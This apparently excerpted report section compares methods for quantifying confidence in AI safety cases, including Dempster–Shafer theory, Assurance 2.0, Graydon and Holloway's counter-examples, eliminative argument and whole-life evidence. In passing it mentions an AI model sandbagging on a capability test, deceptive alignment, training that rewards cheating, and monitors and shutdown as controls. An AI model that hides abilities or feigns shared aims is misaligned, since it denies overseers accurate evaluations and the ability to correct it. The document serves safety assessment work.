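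$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 \approx 0.99$$

Assurance 2.0 also assumes a system that is better understood than frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and they deal with AI in separate work. AI developers know how they trained a model, but they understand far less about how it produces its answers.

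### Belief, disbelief and ignorance

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing 100% among belief in a claim, disbelief in it and ignorance. The plausibility of the claim is belief plus ignorance, which is the highest that belief could rise if all the missing evidence turned out to be favourable.

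Suppose that two evaluations test whether a model lacks a dangerous ability:

| | It lacks the ability | It has the ability | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second evaluation | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Dempster's rule multiplies every entry in the first row by every entry in the second. Three of the products favour inability:

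$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.63$$

Two products are contradictory, because one evaluation favours ability and the other inability:

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.17$$

The rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, so belief in inability becomes $0.63/0.83 \approx 0.76$. Its plausibility is 0.87.

The rule assumes that the two evaluations are independent. Counting a copy of the first evaluation as a second one raises belief in inability from 60% to 82% and lowers ignorance from 30% to 10%, with no new evidence. AI evaluations that share a grader or a set of prompts are partial copies of each other.

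Strong conflict causes a different problem, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made well known. Two investigators disagree about why a model failed a test. One is 99% sure that it lacked the ability, the other is 99% sure that it was sandbagging, and both put the remaining 1% on a software bug. The rule discards 99.99% of the total as contradictory, and belief in a bug becomes 100% because it is the only explanation that both allow.

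This absurd answer comes partly from the inputs, since ordinary probability also gives it if each investigator completely rules out the other's main explanation. If both had left 1% as unknown, taking it from their favoured explanation, belief in a bug would be only about 1.5%. Anyone who reports a combined belief should at least report how much conflict the rule discarded.

Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They also think the theory is poorly suited to the steps of a safety argument, which are matters of logic. The distinction between disbelief and ignorance is still worth keeping, because an untested claim needs different work from one with mixed results.

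### Counter-examples to twelve techniques

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. A method's inventors usually supported it with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer.

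Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then changed it to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counter-examples for nine of the twelve methods. Because they used variants of the original examples, it was harder for a method's inventor to reply that the reviewers had misused the method.

In one example, a safety claim rested on having identified and eliminated two hazards, and assessors were 85% confident that the hazard list was complete. The method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, meaning that the list was almost certainly incomplete, the method still gave 86.4% confidence that the system was safe.

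Other methods could hide one bad claim among many good ones. For example, a plain average of nineteen claims at 95% and one at 5% is 90.5%, although the one weak claim may be enough to cause an accident.

Averages can also depend on how an assessor divides the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the assessor splits the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

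Bloomfield and Rushby reply that, under Assurance 2.0, an argument with a claim held with 5% confidence, or with an almost certainly incomplete hazard list, would be rejected before anyone calculated a number. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so the result in the first example would be 76.5% before the change and 0.009% after it. They call the example with ten smaller claims contrived, because splitting a set of tests into ten parts would leave less evidence for each part and so lower confidence in each.

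The reply works well for the extreme examples, but less well for a weak claim that passes the logical check. Nineteen claims at 99% and one at 70% still average 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that looking at the separate probabilities will expose such weak points. Decision-makers may see only the total, so a developer should also show them the lowest values.

The reply also doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's main complaint. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies showing that the numbers could be trusted for decisions about critical systems. A method can handle every known counter-example and still give numbers that don't match how often its claims turn out to be true.

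### Removing reasons for doubt

Eliminative argument starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it (each is called a defeater). The idea goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620, and Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed it into a method for safety cases. Some supporters give the result as a count, such as seven of eight defeaters refuted.

A count of defeaters needs no probabilities and shows a reviewer exactly which doubts remain, but it treats all doubts as equal. If one defeater has a 30% chance of being right and seven others have a 1% chance each, a developer who removes the seven small ones still leaves about four-fifths of the doubt in place. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore relates confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

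The count can also favor a team that thinks of fewer defeaters. A team that thinks of eight and removes them all gets a perfect score, while a more thorough team that finds twenty and removes eighteen scores lower. Removing every defeater on a list shows that a system is safe only if the list covers every way the system could be unsafe. The cyber template and Waymo's hazard analysis needed the same side-claim.

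The method probably helps most by giving reviewers a reason to look for objections instead of support. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a report of its successful use on real systems. A helpful review process is some evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that a system with more defeaters removed has fewer accidents.

### Evidence from the whole life of the system

The methods so far start with an argument somebody has already written. Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that many AI safety cases begin too late. They say developers typically argue that a model is safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test their engines against bird strikes, but they argue for safety mainly from the decisions engineers made throughout development.

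This matches the calculations for aircraft testing, where most of the confidence came from what engineers knew before the tests. For an AI model, evidence from before the tests might include how the developer filtered the training data and whether the training rewarded cheating. It will usually be weaker than for an engine, because developers can't predict a model's behaviour from its training nearly as well as engineers can predict an engine's from its design.

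Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. They examine help with weapons of mass destruction as one hazard and also deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Their example shows what evidence a developer could collect at each stage, but they do not calculate how likely the controls are to fail together.

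They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI. Multiplying probability by severity also fails if someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, because any chance of it then gives an infinite risk. They point instead to the British principle that developers should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

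That principle lets a developer compare two options without knowing the exact risk of either, so it suits numbers that are more useful for comparison than as absolute values. But somebody has to judge which costs are disproportionate, and a company racing to release its model has a motive to count too many of them as disproportionate. The principle also doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether the remaining risk is one in a million or one in a hundred.

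Habli and other researchers at the University of York extend the argument to the whole system. Their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument treats the AI model as one part of a system that also includes people, other equipment and a particular setting. RobotCorp, the imaginary robot maker, needed this wider view because Google DeepMind's case for the model assumed oversight that RobotCorp didn't have. A whole-system argument makes such assumptions visible to reviewers, but they still need a method for weighing the uncertainty.

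### Which methods anyone has tested

The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What experts must supply | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed-argument formula | The chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one | A corrected risk | The risk after a flaw is often a guess |
| Conservative bound | One claim and their confidence in it | An upper limit on the chance of failure | Demands very high confidence |
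| Assurance 2.0 | A sound argument, then confidence in each part | Confidence in the top-level claim | The result depends heavily on the chosen rule |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Belief, disbelief and ignorance for each item | A range from belief to plausibility | Counts shared evidence twice and discards conflict |
| Eliminative argument | A list of defeaters and their refutations | The doubts that remain | Leaves out doubts nobody thought of |

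The flawed-argument formula and the conservative bound follow from the rules of probability, so they don't need testing against accidents. The estimates that people put into them do need testing, and there is much less evidence that those are accurate. Retraction rates give a rough idea of how often published arguments fail, but they aren't evidence that an assessor who claims 99.91% confidence is justified in doing so.

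Only two of the twelve techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed came with any empirical assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby support their newer method with worked examples, but admit that some of the numbers in one example were "plucked from the air". In a March 2026 version of their report, they still recommend the method only as an additional tool, after logic and the search for defeaters.

Quantitative risk models, rather than methods for rating arguments, have come closest to being tested against outcomes. Fifty years of reactor operation provide a rough check on the 1975 forecast of reactor risk. Waymo's road record is a better check on a safety claim, but the company reached that claim through a committee's judgement, so the record doesn't test any formula.

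Accidents are too rare to test most methods this way, but the claims lower down in a safety case are often easier to check. Assessors could record their confidence in a hundred such claims, for instance that staff will shut a model down on time or that a monitor will catch a planted attack, and then check which were true. If they were 95% confident in each claim, about five should turn out false. Ten or more false claims would be a warning, since well-calibrated assessors would see that many only about 3% of the time if the claims were independent.
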